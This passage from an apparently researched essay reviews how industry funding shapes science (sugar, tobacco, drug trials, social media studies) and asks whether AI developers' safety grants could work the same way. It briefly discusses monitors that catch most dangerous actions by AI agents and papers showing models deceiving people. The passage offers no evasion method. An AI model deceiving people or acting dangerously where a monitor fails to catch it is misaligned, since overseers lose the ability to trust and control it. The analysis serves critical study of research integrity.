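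Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) disputed this in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* They drew on archives and oral history and found no "smoking gun", according to CUNY School of Public Health's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). They argued that by the 1960s the view that dietary fat was a likely risk factor for heart disease already prevailed among scientists close to the National Institutes of Health and the American Heart Association, and that it was based on extensive research. Mark Hegsted, one of the Harvard scientists, had published an influential paper on fat and cholesterol two years before he received the foundation's money, according to *The Reality Behind the 'Big Sugar' Conspiracy Theory*, a commentary from the think tank Reason Foundation. The dairy and egg industries, meanwhile, funded John Yudkin, the main scientist arguing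 that sugar caused heart disease.

The San Francisco researchers replied in *Science* with *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), which complained that their critics had relied on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary instead of the team's peer-reviewed papers. The complaint is fair if true, but it does not change the date of Hegsted's paper. A later history, *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, is more relevant. It claims that sugar industry money had quietly reached Fredrick Stare, the founder of Harvard's nutrition department, from 1944. If so, the industry's support may have come before his opinions about fat, although the early Harvard project it names concerned tooth decay.

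Even if Johns and Oppenheimer are right, the sugar companies may have benefited from the research they funded. They paid people who already blamed fat to write more about it, and readers of the 1967 review could not allow for a sponsor they did not know about. This is distraction through mainstream science, and it works without anyone changing their mind. Kearns and colleagues make a separate and more serious charge in their study of rodent experiments, which presents data suggesting that in 1970 the foundation withheld evidence of a possible link between sugar and bladder cancer. That would be concealment, and scientists who followed the mainstream view of fat would bear no responsibility for it.

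### Drawing attention to a policy's side effects

A company can also admit that its product does harm but object to the proposed solution. O'Connor and Freeborn give the example of American politicians, backed by oil and gas interests, who have blamed offshore wind turbines for whale deaths. Scientists do worry about how turbines affect whales and have published studies on this, so the politicians can cite real research.

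The philosophers' worked example gives a value of 1 to reducing the effects of global warming and −1 to harming birds. If more wind power has a 0.8 chance of the benefit and a 0.5 chance of the harm, it is worth 0.3 overall. If new evidence raises the chance of harm to birds to 0.9, the total falls to −0.1. The new evidence may be accurate, but wind power looks bad because the example gives harming birds as much weight as reducing the effects of global warming. If a reader gave birds a fifth of that weight, wind power would still be worth 0.62. Research on side effects misleads most easily when people hear that a side effect exists but not how large it is.

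The complaint that regulation stifles innovation, which Birhane and colleagues often found in news stories about AI companies, is an argument of this kind, and it may well be true of a particular law. Legislators judging that law would need to know how much it would reduce innovation and how much harm it would prevent. Safety grants pay for research on the harm, so in this respect they help to make the evidence less one-sided. Research that a developer commissioned on the drawbacks of regulation would deserve more suspicion.

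### Remedies that work in part

Distracting mitigations are the form of industrial distraction closest to funded safety research, because so much of that research seeks remedies. O'Connor and Freeborn's historical examples include filter cigarettes, plastic recycling and a vaccine against tooth decay.

In their calculation, a reader starts with a belief of 0.6 that sugar causes tooth decay and 0.1 that an effective vaccine exists. The probability of an increase in decay is 0.9 if sugar is harmful and there is no vaccine, 0.2 if sugar is harmful but there is a vaccine, and 0.1 if sugar is harmless. When the reader learns that decay has increased, the belief that sugar is harmful should rise to about 0.93, because nothing else explains the increase well. If the reader then becomes convinced that the vaccine exists, that belief falls to 0.75. Even harmful sugar would seldom cause much decay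 with a vaccine in use, so the increase is weaker evidence that sugar is harmful.

The vaccine has more effect on what the reader expects in future. On the same figures, the reader should give an increase in decay a probability of about 0.54 before it happens. Belief in the vaccine lowers that to 0.16, and someone who expects so little decay has little reason to want limits on sugar.

A company can combine the two methods, as the tobacco industry did when it talked about asbestos and also sold filters. In the philosophers' example of this combination, when a reader comes to believe in a remedy, their confidence that the product is to blame falls from 0.76 to 0.63. Their confidence that the other cause is to blame rises from 0.54 to 0.77, although they have learned nothing new about that cause.

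O'Connor and Freeborn argue that distracting mitigations, unlike the other forms, normally require false claims, because an industry whose remedy could really prevent the harm would need no propaganda. Filters do not prevent the harms of smoking and no tooth-decay vaccine exists, so the companies had to mislead people about them. This argument works well for remedies that either succeed or fail completely, but less well for those in between, where a company can say truthfully that a remedy helps and leave people to assume that it helps enough. O'Connor and Freeborn come close to conceding this when they discuss carbon capture. They allow that it might one day greatly reduce the harm from fossil fuels, yet they call the industry's promotion of it a harmful distraction because its benefits are still unclear.

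The search for a safer cigarette is a good test of their claim. From 1967 to 1980 the US National Cancer Institute ran a programme in which academic and tobacco industry scientists worked on a less hazardous cigarette with reduced tar, according to London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *'Safer smoking' debates need to be informed by history, warn health experts*. The institute invited industry representatives to join the planning committee, the Tobacco Working Group. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* explains that the institute assumed the manufacturers wanted to promote safer cigarettes and had expertise that it lacked. The companies would also have to produce any new design, and the institute thought they would cooperate if it approached them positively. People make much the same case for working with AI developers, whose staff know the models best and would have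 to install any safeguard.

This programme could reassure smokers without anyone lying. Luther Terry, the Surgeon General who issued the 1964 report on smoking, had thought better filters a promising line of research. In 1970, smokers could truthfully be told that government scientists were developing a less hazardous cigarette, and this gave them a reason to put off quitting. A low-tar cigarette might be less dangerous when smoked by a laboratory machine but do more harm in practice, if people draw harder on it or switch to it instead of quitting. Health researchers later concluded that low-tar cigarettes had made matters worse.

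Gio Batta Gori, who directed the institute's programme, still maintained that companies could make progressively less hazardous cigarettes, and he may be right about the product. He was writing about the Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001), which he said called for an official agency to regulate how companies make and advertise reduced-risk products. Such an agency could let companies sell a partial remedy but stop them from presenting it as a complete one.

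The working group is imperfect evidence about industrial distraction, because a government agency ran the programme. Even so, it shows that a remedy can distract without being fraudulent. Officials and scientists can pursue it sincerely, and the public can still relax too soon.

AI safety methods will probably work in part as well. Suppose researchers invent a monitor that catches nine in ten dangerous actions by AI agents. That would be a real advance, and the paper reporting it would be accurate. If agents were given the same amount of work, undetected dangerous actions would fall by 90 per cent, and some loosening of the rules might be justified. But undetected dangerous actions would double if developers responded to the monitor by giving agents twenty times as much work. The monitor might also catch a smaller share of dangerous actions by a more capable model than the ones the researchers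 tested. Whether it becomes a distracting mitigation therefore depends on what the developer does and claims afterwards. Legislators who hear that a method works would need to ask how often it fails, on which models, and how much more use of AI it is meant to permit.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics make a broader charge of distraction, that warnings that AI could end humanity draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as reproducing social biases. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the charge is right, it also applies to developers' safety grants, since many of those grants pay for work on severe future dangers.

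The charge differs from the one against Coca-Cola. Soft drinks and inactivity are competing explanations of the same harm, so evidence for one lowers suspicion of the other. Extinction and biased hiring software are separate harms, and believing in the first gives no logical reason to doubt the second. Concern about one could distract from the other only if they compete for limited attention, money or time.

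*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction charge by considering whether each effect that critics attribute to talk of extinction is real, whether the talk causes it, and whether it diverts anything from work on present harms. For example, critics say that the talk increases hype and investment. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

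Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

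This is good evidence that people do not have a fixed supply of worry, at least over the length of a survey. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. A few headlines are far less exposure than years of publicity. Participants could also take on a new worry without giving up an old one, whereas a funder with a fixed budget or a doctoral student with one thesis to write has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people see AI, also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

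Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the kind of distraction Coca-Cola practised, because their headlines did not offer a rival explanation for a harm. A closer test would start from a harm with several possible causes, such as a teenager's distress after months of talking to a chatbot. Researchers could show people accurate studies of family conflict or lack of sleep, then ask how much they blamed the chatbot. If O'Connor and Freeborn's model describes real readers, people shown these studies would blame the chatbot less.

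## Sponsorship bias and industrial selection: changed results and chosen researchers

A sponsor's money can shift a body of evidence by changing what scientists report, or by changing which scientists do most of the work. Sponsorship bias is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that favour the sponsor. Industrial selection occurs when a company changes a field by funding honest researchers whose methods or questions already suit it. A careful reader may catch a distorted result by checking a study's data, but could check every paper in a field and still miss industrial selection, because each paper may be sound.

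### Sponsored trials in medicine

Most measurements of sponsorship bias come from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that reports of clinical trials usually declare who paid, and that trials in one area are often similar enough to compare. Lundh and colleagues pooled many such comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

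The reviewers expressed most of their findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that something happened 1.27 times as often in company-sponsored studies as in others. At that ratio, if 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would too.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
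|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on the product's harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate for whether products work, low for overall conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms runs from well below 1 to nearly 3, so the four papers cannot show whether sponsorship made any difference there.

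Sponsored trials did at least as well as other trials on the usual quality checks. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference in how researchers randomised patients, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored trials did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checks cannot explain the bias they found.

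A company may get more favourable results by testing its drug against a weak rival, or by measuring the outcome on which the drug does best. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to expect will work, which would produce more favourable results without misleading anyone. Nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random, so this kind of comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the money from the choice of what to fund, although the reviewers wrote that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results.

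The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain innocently. Choosing a promising drug should make both the results and the conclusions more favorable, but it gives authors no reason to claim more than their data support. Although only six papers measured the mismatch, it is the review's most direct sign that sponsorship affects what scientists write.

More recent trials also tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials and reports that 92 per cent of those with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's treatment, against 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Making the full protocol available had no clear effect: 90 per cent of trials with an available protocol favoured the sponsor, against 84 per cent of the rest. Doctors may cite successful treatments more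 often than failures, so these percentages probably overstate how often sponsored trials succeed in general.

### Tobacco money and scientists' conclusions

Sponsorship may matter more in a review article, because its author has to judge mixed evidence. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After accounting for each review's quality, topic, year of publication and peer review status, Barnes and Bero found that an author's tie to the industry was the only factor associated with this conclusion.

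This gap, 94 per cent against 13 per cent, is far larger than the one in drug trials. Differences between products cannot explain it, because all the reviewers were writing about the same hazard. But the companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, so we cannot tell from the gap whether money changed anyone's mind.

Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight show a similar pattern, though in much smaller numbers. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found favourable results in three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies, against one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. The risk ratio is about 17, but its confidence interval runs from about 2 to 127. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so rejecting poor-quality reviews would have excluded most of the independent ones too.

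Turner and Spilich (1997), in *Research into smoking or nicotine and human cognitive performance*, compared the conclusions of 91 papers on a subject where tobacco companies hoped for favorable results. Scientists acknowledged tobacco industry support in 35 of the papers, and these typically reported that nicotine or smoking improved mental performance. The other papers were more evenly divided. Any scientist who took tobacco money without disclosing it would have been counted as independent, which could have hidden part of the gap.

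The scientists with tobacco support may have been closer to the truth. A later meta-analysis, which pooled results from many experiments, found that nicotine or smoking improved performance in six of nine areas, including attention and some kinds of memory. A pooled analysis can inherit the biases of its studies, so this does not settle the matter. Comparing funded and unfunded papers can establish that conclusions are associated with funding, but not which conclusions are right.

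Tobacco companies could use the findings of research they funded even if those findings were correct. After the Surgeon General's 1988 report on nicotine addiction, the companies, particularly R.J. Reynolds, promoted nicotine's benefits more heavily. They funded studies of its effects on cognition and publicised the results.

### How drug companies chose a method by choosing researchers

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that a company can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Its main example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

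In the late 1970s researchers believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, and hoped that suppressing these heartbeats with drugs would save lives. The Harvard professor Bernard Lown, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make some patients worse and that most people with irregular heartbeats needed no treatment. His group tested drugs by counting deaths, which took years. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

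Drug companies sought out researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. The companies arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate their drugs, where one speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether the drugs prevented deaths. The companies neither attacked nor funded scientists who preferred stricter tests. When Winkle found a possible deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies, they cancelled his contracts.

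The researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, which brought them influence. They wrote textbooks, organised symposia and advised the regulator. Scientists without company money also took up the quicker measure, and doctors prescribed the drugs widely. In 1989 the investigators in a randomised trial reported that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

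Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with the companies. Many company-funded researchers also played leading parts in the trial that exposed the danger. Both facts count against the idea that the companies had bought their opinions.

The case shows less clearly how much the companies' choices mattered. A quick, cheap test would have attracted some researchers without any help from industry. The cancelled contracts may also have warned other scientists against looking too hard for side effects, in which case the companies were putting pressure on individuals as well as selecting among them. Holman and Bruner accept that there were conflicts of interest but argue that these were not the main cause.

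### A model in which funding changes nobody's mind

To separate selection from pressure, Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty simulated scientists try to find out which of two options is better. In the version based on the heart drugs, withholding the drug succeeds 50 per cent of the time and giving it succeeds 45 per cent.

Each scientist has a slightly different method, and the measure they use may make the drug look better or worse than it is. In every round, each scientist runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they currently think is better and shares the results with colleagues. They all then revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence.

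Occasionally a scientist leaves and a newcomer replaces them. The newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, and scientists who run more trials are more likely to be copied. Someone who runs 100 trials is twice as likely to be copied as someone who runs 50. This represents how productive researchers train more students.

The company's only action is to pay for extra trials by scientists whose methods favour the drug by more than a set margin, three percentage points in the main simulations. This alone made the scientists less likely to settle on the better option, and larger payments made this even less likely. When all the scientists used the same method, the company could not select some over others, and the effect disappeared.

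Even without a company in the simulation, scientists became more likely to settle on the worse option as their methods grew more different. Company money therefore added to a weakness that the field already had. In the model, newcomers copy productive colleagues without judging whether those colleagues' methods work, which probably exaggerates how easily a bad method spreads among real scientists.

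Holman and Bruner then added a public agency that funds any scientist who runs enough trials, and this made the bias worse. In their model, scientists' unaided output is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials and the agency's threshold is 75, so about half of them qualify. A scientist with 20 extra trials from the company needs only 55 of their own, and about nine in ten have that many. The agency therefore unintentionally favours the scientists the company chose. When the agency ignored company-funded trials, its funding greatly improved the scientists' chances of finding the better option.

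### An invented example: two tests for AI hazards

The same process could occur in AI safety research. In an example with invented numbers, 100 researchers look for hazards in AI models. Half use a narrow test that finds 20 per cent of hazards, and half use a broad test that finds 60 per cent. A developer likes the narrow test, perhaps because it is quick, and gives the researchers who use it enough computing power to double their output. When these researchers retire, universities replace them with students of the two groups in proportion to how much each group published.

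Researchers who use the narrow test now publish two papers for every one from researchers who use the broad test, so their students take two-thirds of the next generation's posts. The developer continues to double the output of the narrow-test group, and its ratio to the broad-test group rises from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1.

| Generation | Posts held by narrow-test researchers | Posts held by broad-test researchers | Hazards an average researcher finds |
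|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 28% |
| 4 | 89% | 11% | 24% |

Average detection falls from 40 per cent to about 24 per cent, even though nobody alters a result or gives up a method they believe in. Each paper from the narrow-test group may accurately report what the test found.

Selection is most dangerous where few outsiders have enough access to a model to run their own tests. If one randomly chosen team tests a new model, selection lowers its chance of finding a given hazard from 40 to 24 per cent. If dozens of teams test the model and share their findings, a few researchers with the broad test may catch most of what the others miss.

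The process can also improve a field. If the developer doubled the output of the broad-test researchers instead, average detection would rise to about 56 per cent by the fourth generation. A developer that wants to find faults before its customers do has some reason to choose the broad test. If it backed the narrow test anyway, another funder could keep the two groups level by doubling the output of the broad-test researchers.

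Nobody has a complete list of a model's hazards, so nobody knows whether a test finds 20 per cent of them or 60. Cardiologists could eventually settle their dispute by counting deaths. AI researchers can partly settle theirs by planting known faults in a model and seeing which methods find them, but a test that finds planted faults well may do worse on faults that arise on their own.

AI developers that run fellowships can select researchers, because their preferences influence who gets time and computing resources. It is not known whether they favour methods that find fewer problems.

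### Selective sharing

A company can also mislead people by finding and promoting independent research that happens to help it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this selective sharing. The tobacco committee's pamphlets are an example.

Their simulation has scientists, policymakers and a propagandist. The scientists compare an established option, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. The policymakers start out sceptical of the new option and do no research of their own, but they hear from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only those that favour the established option.

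Chance alone produces many misleading results that a propagandist can use. Suppose the new option really succeeds 55 per cent of the time and a scientist tries it ten times. There is about a 26 per cent chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and so look worse than the old one. If 20 scientists each do this, about five will get a misleading result. With 100 tries each, each scientist's chance of a misleading result drops to about 13 per cent, and with 1,000 it is less than one in a thousand.

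In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the right answer while the policymakers became almost certain of the wrong one. The policymakers did better if they listened to more scientists, if the options differed more, or if each study was larger. Adding scientists to the field often made things worse for policymakers who still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to choose from.

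Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who pays for research and publishes only the helpful part. Tiny studies worked best. With enough money for 1,000 tries, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one try each and publish only the 450 or so failures. A single study of 1,000 tries would almost certainly favour the better option, leaving nothing useful to publish. Even so, sharing other people's results was often more effective, because it cost less and readers could not dismiss the studies as industry-funded.

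A journalist can do some of the same damage by accident. When the modellers replaced the propagandist with a reporter who always presented one result from each side, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen all the evidence.

The policymakers in the model are easier to fool than real ones should be. They treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had picked them, and may count a study twice if they also hear of it from the scientist who did it. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist's influence but did not change the general pattern. Weatherall and colleagues left modeling policymakers who discount a biased source to later work. A legislator who knows that a cigarette company compiled a pamphlet can discount it somewhat, so selective sharing is probably most effective when its source is hidden.

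Selective sharing and industrial selection reinforce each other. A company that funds researchers whose methods tend to favour it gets more favourable papers, and can then publicise the best of them. An AI developer could do this with outside safety tests. If many teams ran small tests on a model, some would miss a real fault by chance, and the developer could show legislators only those results without falsifying any of them.

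### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Social media research offers the closest look at company ties in a technology field. Researchers in this field depend on the platforms for data and permission to run experiments, and some platform owners also develop AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for links between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google and Microsoft.

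They counted a link if a company had funded or employed an author, or if the author had worked with its employees, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure policies cover. At least one author had such a link in 49 per cent of the papers, but a reader could have learned of a link from the paper itself in only 20 per cent. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared that they had no competing interests, 42 per cent had a link.

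A link of this kind can be slight. Past collaboration was the most common type, and one author's earlier work with a Google employee was enough for a whole team's paper to count as linked, even if the paper was about another company's platform. Only 21 per cent of individual authors had any link. However, public records also omit many links. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded those academics.

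The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the companies' support, measured by adding up each author's years of funding from or collaboration with each company. Nearly all authors with six or more of the papers had a link to a company. Papers with links had about twice the impact of the others, on average, across measures such as citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents.

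Under Holman and Bruner's model, we would expect a small, well-supported and influential group of scientists. But companies may prefer to work with scientists who are already prominent, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the prominence or the work with companies came first.

About a third of the academic editors also had company links, as did about 30 per cent of the peer reviewers whose names the journals published. The team estimated from these figures that only one paper in five had no such links among its authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate is less reliable than the others because it depends on anonymous reviewers resembling the 82 who agreed to be named.

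The links were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer studies of users' behaviour to studies of their own products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not measure sponsorship bias, because they did not compare the findings of linked and independent papers on the same subject. They also could not tell whether companies had changed scientists' interests or had picked scientists who already shared the companies' interests.

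*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier paper led by Bak-Coleman, gives an example of how companies might select researchers. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing undesirable posts. A psychologist who already believed in labels would need no persuasion to study them. Even excellent experiments on labels could reveal little about whether a platform's design had helped the posts to spread.

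### What is known about AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the largest comparison of company-funded and other AI papers, measures the influence of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. In the last five of those years, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another.

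If companies favour certain methods, this influence would help those methods spread, but the citation figures do not show that companies favour any. Company money may also pay for larger experiments that deserve more attention. The study did not examine whether the papers' conclusions suited the companies that funded them.

Other work gives reasons to expect bias in AI research without measuring it. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which concerns research on software that processes human language, takes its evidence that funding can skew findings from medicine and nutrition. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 paper on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed affiliations with companies that future rules might affect. These affiliations should have been disclosed, but they do not show that the paper's argument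 was wrong or that its authors would have written something different without them.

No known study measures sponsorship bias in AI safety research, so the size of the bias and even its direction are unknown. Figures from drug trials are a poor substitute, because a drug company nearly always wants its trial to show that the drug works. An AI developer's interests are more mixed. A paper that shows a model deceiving people could embarrass the company, support its claim to take the danger seriously, or help it sell a safeguard.

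Researchers could still measure the bias if they decided in advance which results would favour a developer. They could collect funded and independent tests of the same models for the same hazards, and have readers score the results and conclusions separately without knowing who funded each test. They would also have to account for differences in access to the models. A funded team that can see more of a model may find more faults, which could hide a tendency to describe those faults too mildly.

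Anyone trying to tell sponsorship bias from industrial selection would need to follow the same researchers over time, as Holman and Bruner did with Morganroth. If the researchers' conclusions became more favourable to a developer after it began to fund them, the money might have changed their judgement. If their conclusions stayed the same but their output and influence grew, that would suggest selection.

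## Agenda-setting: which questions get studied

Agenda-setting is influence over which questions researchers study, as distinct from influence over what they find. Sound methods and honest results do not protect against it. Suppose a hundred scientists carefully study how to make a product less harmful, and nobody studies what would happen if people used less of it. Every paper may be correct, but the public will still know almost nothing about the effects of using less. Peer reviewers cannot fix this, because they judge only the papers they receive.

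According to *The Science for Profit Model*, an analysis of how corporations influence science, a company can skew a body of evidence by paying for methodologically sound research on topics that are certain to be "safe" for it. Unlike industrial selection, this does not require the company to favour some scientists over others, because the same people can stay in their posts and move to the subjects that have funding.

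### Studies of sponsors and research topics

In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review of research on how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research topics. A scoping review surveys existing studies without combining their results into one estimate. They searched three databases, left out studies that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions, and found 36 articles. The industries included tobacco, pharmaceuticals, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018).

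Nineteen of the articles compared the topics of sponsored and other research, and showed that companies tend to favour research on marketable products, processes and activities. Medical companies fund work on drugs and devices. Food companies prefer studies of single nutrients to studies of whole diets, since a manufacturer can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it.

Another seven articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Companies in these industries chose research topics that supported their policy positions and protected them in court, then promoted those topics to outsiders through conferences and joint committees. The last ten articles reported researchers' own views. Researchers were generally aware that a sponsor could influence their priorities, and those with industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial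 uses. They disagreed about whether industry should help to set the agenda, and those who accepted its money were more likely to say it should.

The comparisons of topics each covered a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the money changed what scientists studied or went to scientists who already studied it. The evidence is also mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, a study of the biomedical research agenda, cites research that found commercial ties had not significantly skewed academic agendas. It also notes that surveys and interviews can miss such influence, because researchers may not notice what shaped their choice of subject.

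A separate study by Fabbri and colleagues illustrates how lopsided an agenda can be. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40 per cent of the food industry's sponsored projects concerned lack of physical activity and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre belonging to Mars had disclosed enough detail to analyse, according to what appears to be the University of Sydney's account of the same study. The percentages may therefore not apply to other food companies, some of which may have disclosed less because their lists of projects looked worse.

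### The sugar industry and the National Caries Program

The sugar industry's role in an American campaign against tooth decay is a closer parallel to AI developers' funding of safety research than Coca-Cola's exercise research is, because the sugar industry promoted research into real remedies, some of which worked. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reconstructs this history from 319 documents that Roger Adams, a chemist on the industry's scientific advisory board, left to a university archive.

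By 1950 the Sugar Research Foundation, the industry's research body, accepted that evidence linked sugar to tooth decay. It wrote in its annual report that until recently most dentists had thought restricting carbohydrates, particularly sugar, was the only practical way to control decay. The foundation aimed to control it "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

The federal government became a threat to the sugar industry in 1966, when the director of the National Institute of Dental Research, Seymour Kreshover, told President Johnson that a decade of faster research could virtually eradicate tooth decay. The institute's advisers identified three areas for research: making the bacteria in the mouth less destructive, delivering fluoride, and changing what people ate. One of the institute's scientists was already developing an animal test to measure how much decay different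 foods caused, and foods containing sucrose (table sugar) were likely to rank near the top.

In 1967 the foundation began to support Project 269, which Bertram Cohen led at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Certain bacteria turn sucrose into dextrans, sticky molecules that hold the bacteria to the tooth. Cohen used monkeys to look for an enzyme that would break up the dextrans and for a vaccine against decay. Either would have let people go on eating sugar. The project cost $120,000 a year. Chocolate and confectionery companies paid most of this, and the foundation contributed $12,000 over about three years.

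Scientists had reason to take the enzyme seriously because it had shown some promise in rodents. The vaccine was much less likely to work. Government scientists had tried one in hamsters without success, and by 1962 they were suggesting that other measures would be needed. In 1969 the foundation invited G. Neil Jenkins, a British dental professor, to review the field. He questioned both remedies and described fluoridation as the only well-established method that did not depend on patients' cooperation. The foundation went on to promote the enzyme and the vaccine in its advice to the government.

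It had good access to the people who would receive that advice. In 1968 it appointed Philip Ross president and moved its headquarters from New York to Bethesda, near the National Institutes of Health. Ross had run a research grants section at the dental institute. In September 1969 the dental institute's scientific director, Richard Greulich, previewed the government's plans at one of the foundation's symposia. He said that eliminating sucrose would eliminate the problem, but that this was "not practical as a public health measure".

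The following month, a government steering committee met to set priorities for the new National Caries Program (caries is tooth decay). The foundation held its own panel that month, and eight of the committee's nine members sat on it. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had identified sucrose as the worst sugar for certain cavities. His absence may have been chance, but it left the panel without the committee member whose findings most threatened the industry.

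The panel recommended studying which foods cause decay. The industry foundation left this out of its summary list of major approaches, and late in 1969 it sent the government a report on where research should go. The institute's 1971 call for research proposals included 78 per cent of that report. Of the 274 lines in the call that described research priorities, 110 (40 per cent) came from the foundation's text. Officials had copied about a third of those 110 lines word for word and closely paraphrased the rest.

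The call omitted a standard test for ranking foods by the tooth decay they cause. At a government workshop in March 1970, committee member Basil Bibby had reviewed twelve possible methods and explained that parents could use the results to avoid the most destructive snacks. Participants disagreed about which method was best, but nobody argued against developing a standard test.

Much of the research the institute did fund produced nothing useful. Enzyme mouth rinses failed in people, and phosphates added to food did not work. But fluoride applied to the teeth and protective sealants, which the industry had also recommended, did work. Tooth decay in American children fell by more than 30 per cent between the early 1970s and 1980, although 64 per cent of children still had some. Children benefited even though the research agenda had suited the sugar industry.

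The effect of the omission is harder to measure. Bibby recalled in 1990 that the institute had approved one or two small grants on foods and decay, but hundreds of generous awards for work that seemed more scientific. Because the institute was the main funder of American dental research, no group could afford to study the subject properly. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting advertisements to children for foods that cause decay. Lobbying was a major reason this and similar proposals failed. Another reason was that regulators had no standard test for deciding which foods to restrict.

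It is less certain that the sugar industry caused the omission. Kearns and her co-authors, who wrote the history, had documents from only one trade association and could not interview the people involved. Food, confectionery and drug companies had their own interests in the programme. Greulich had called sugar restriction impractical before the industry submitted its report, and the institute was already studying several of the same remedies. The copied text proves that officials relied on the industry's report, but not that they would have funded the food test without it.

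The tobacco companies interfered more openly in the government's search for a safer cigarette. They used their seats on the Tobacco Working Group to oppose funding for projects that threatened them, such as programmes to help smokers quit, and they withheld what they knew about the biological effects of smoke. In her 2006 ruling, Kessler cited their use of the group to block effective tobacco control. The companies could have pursued a safer cigarette, the remedy they preferred, without opposing research into quitting.

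### What AI developers study

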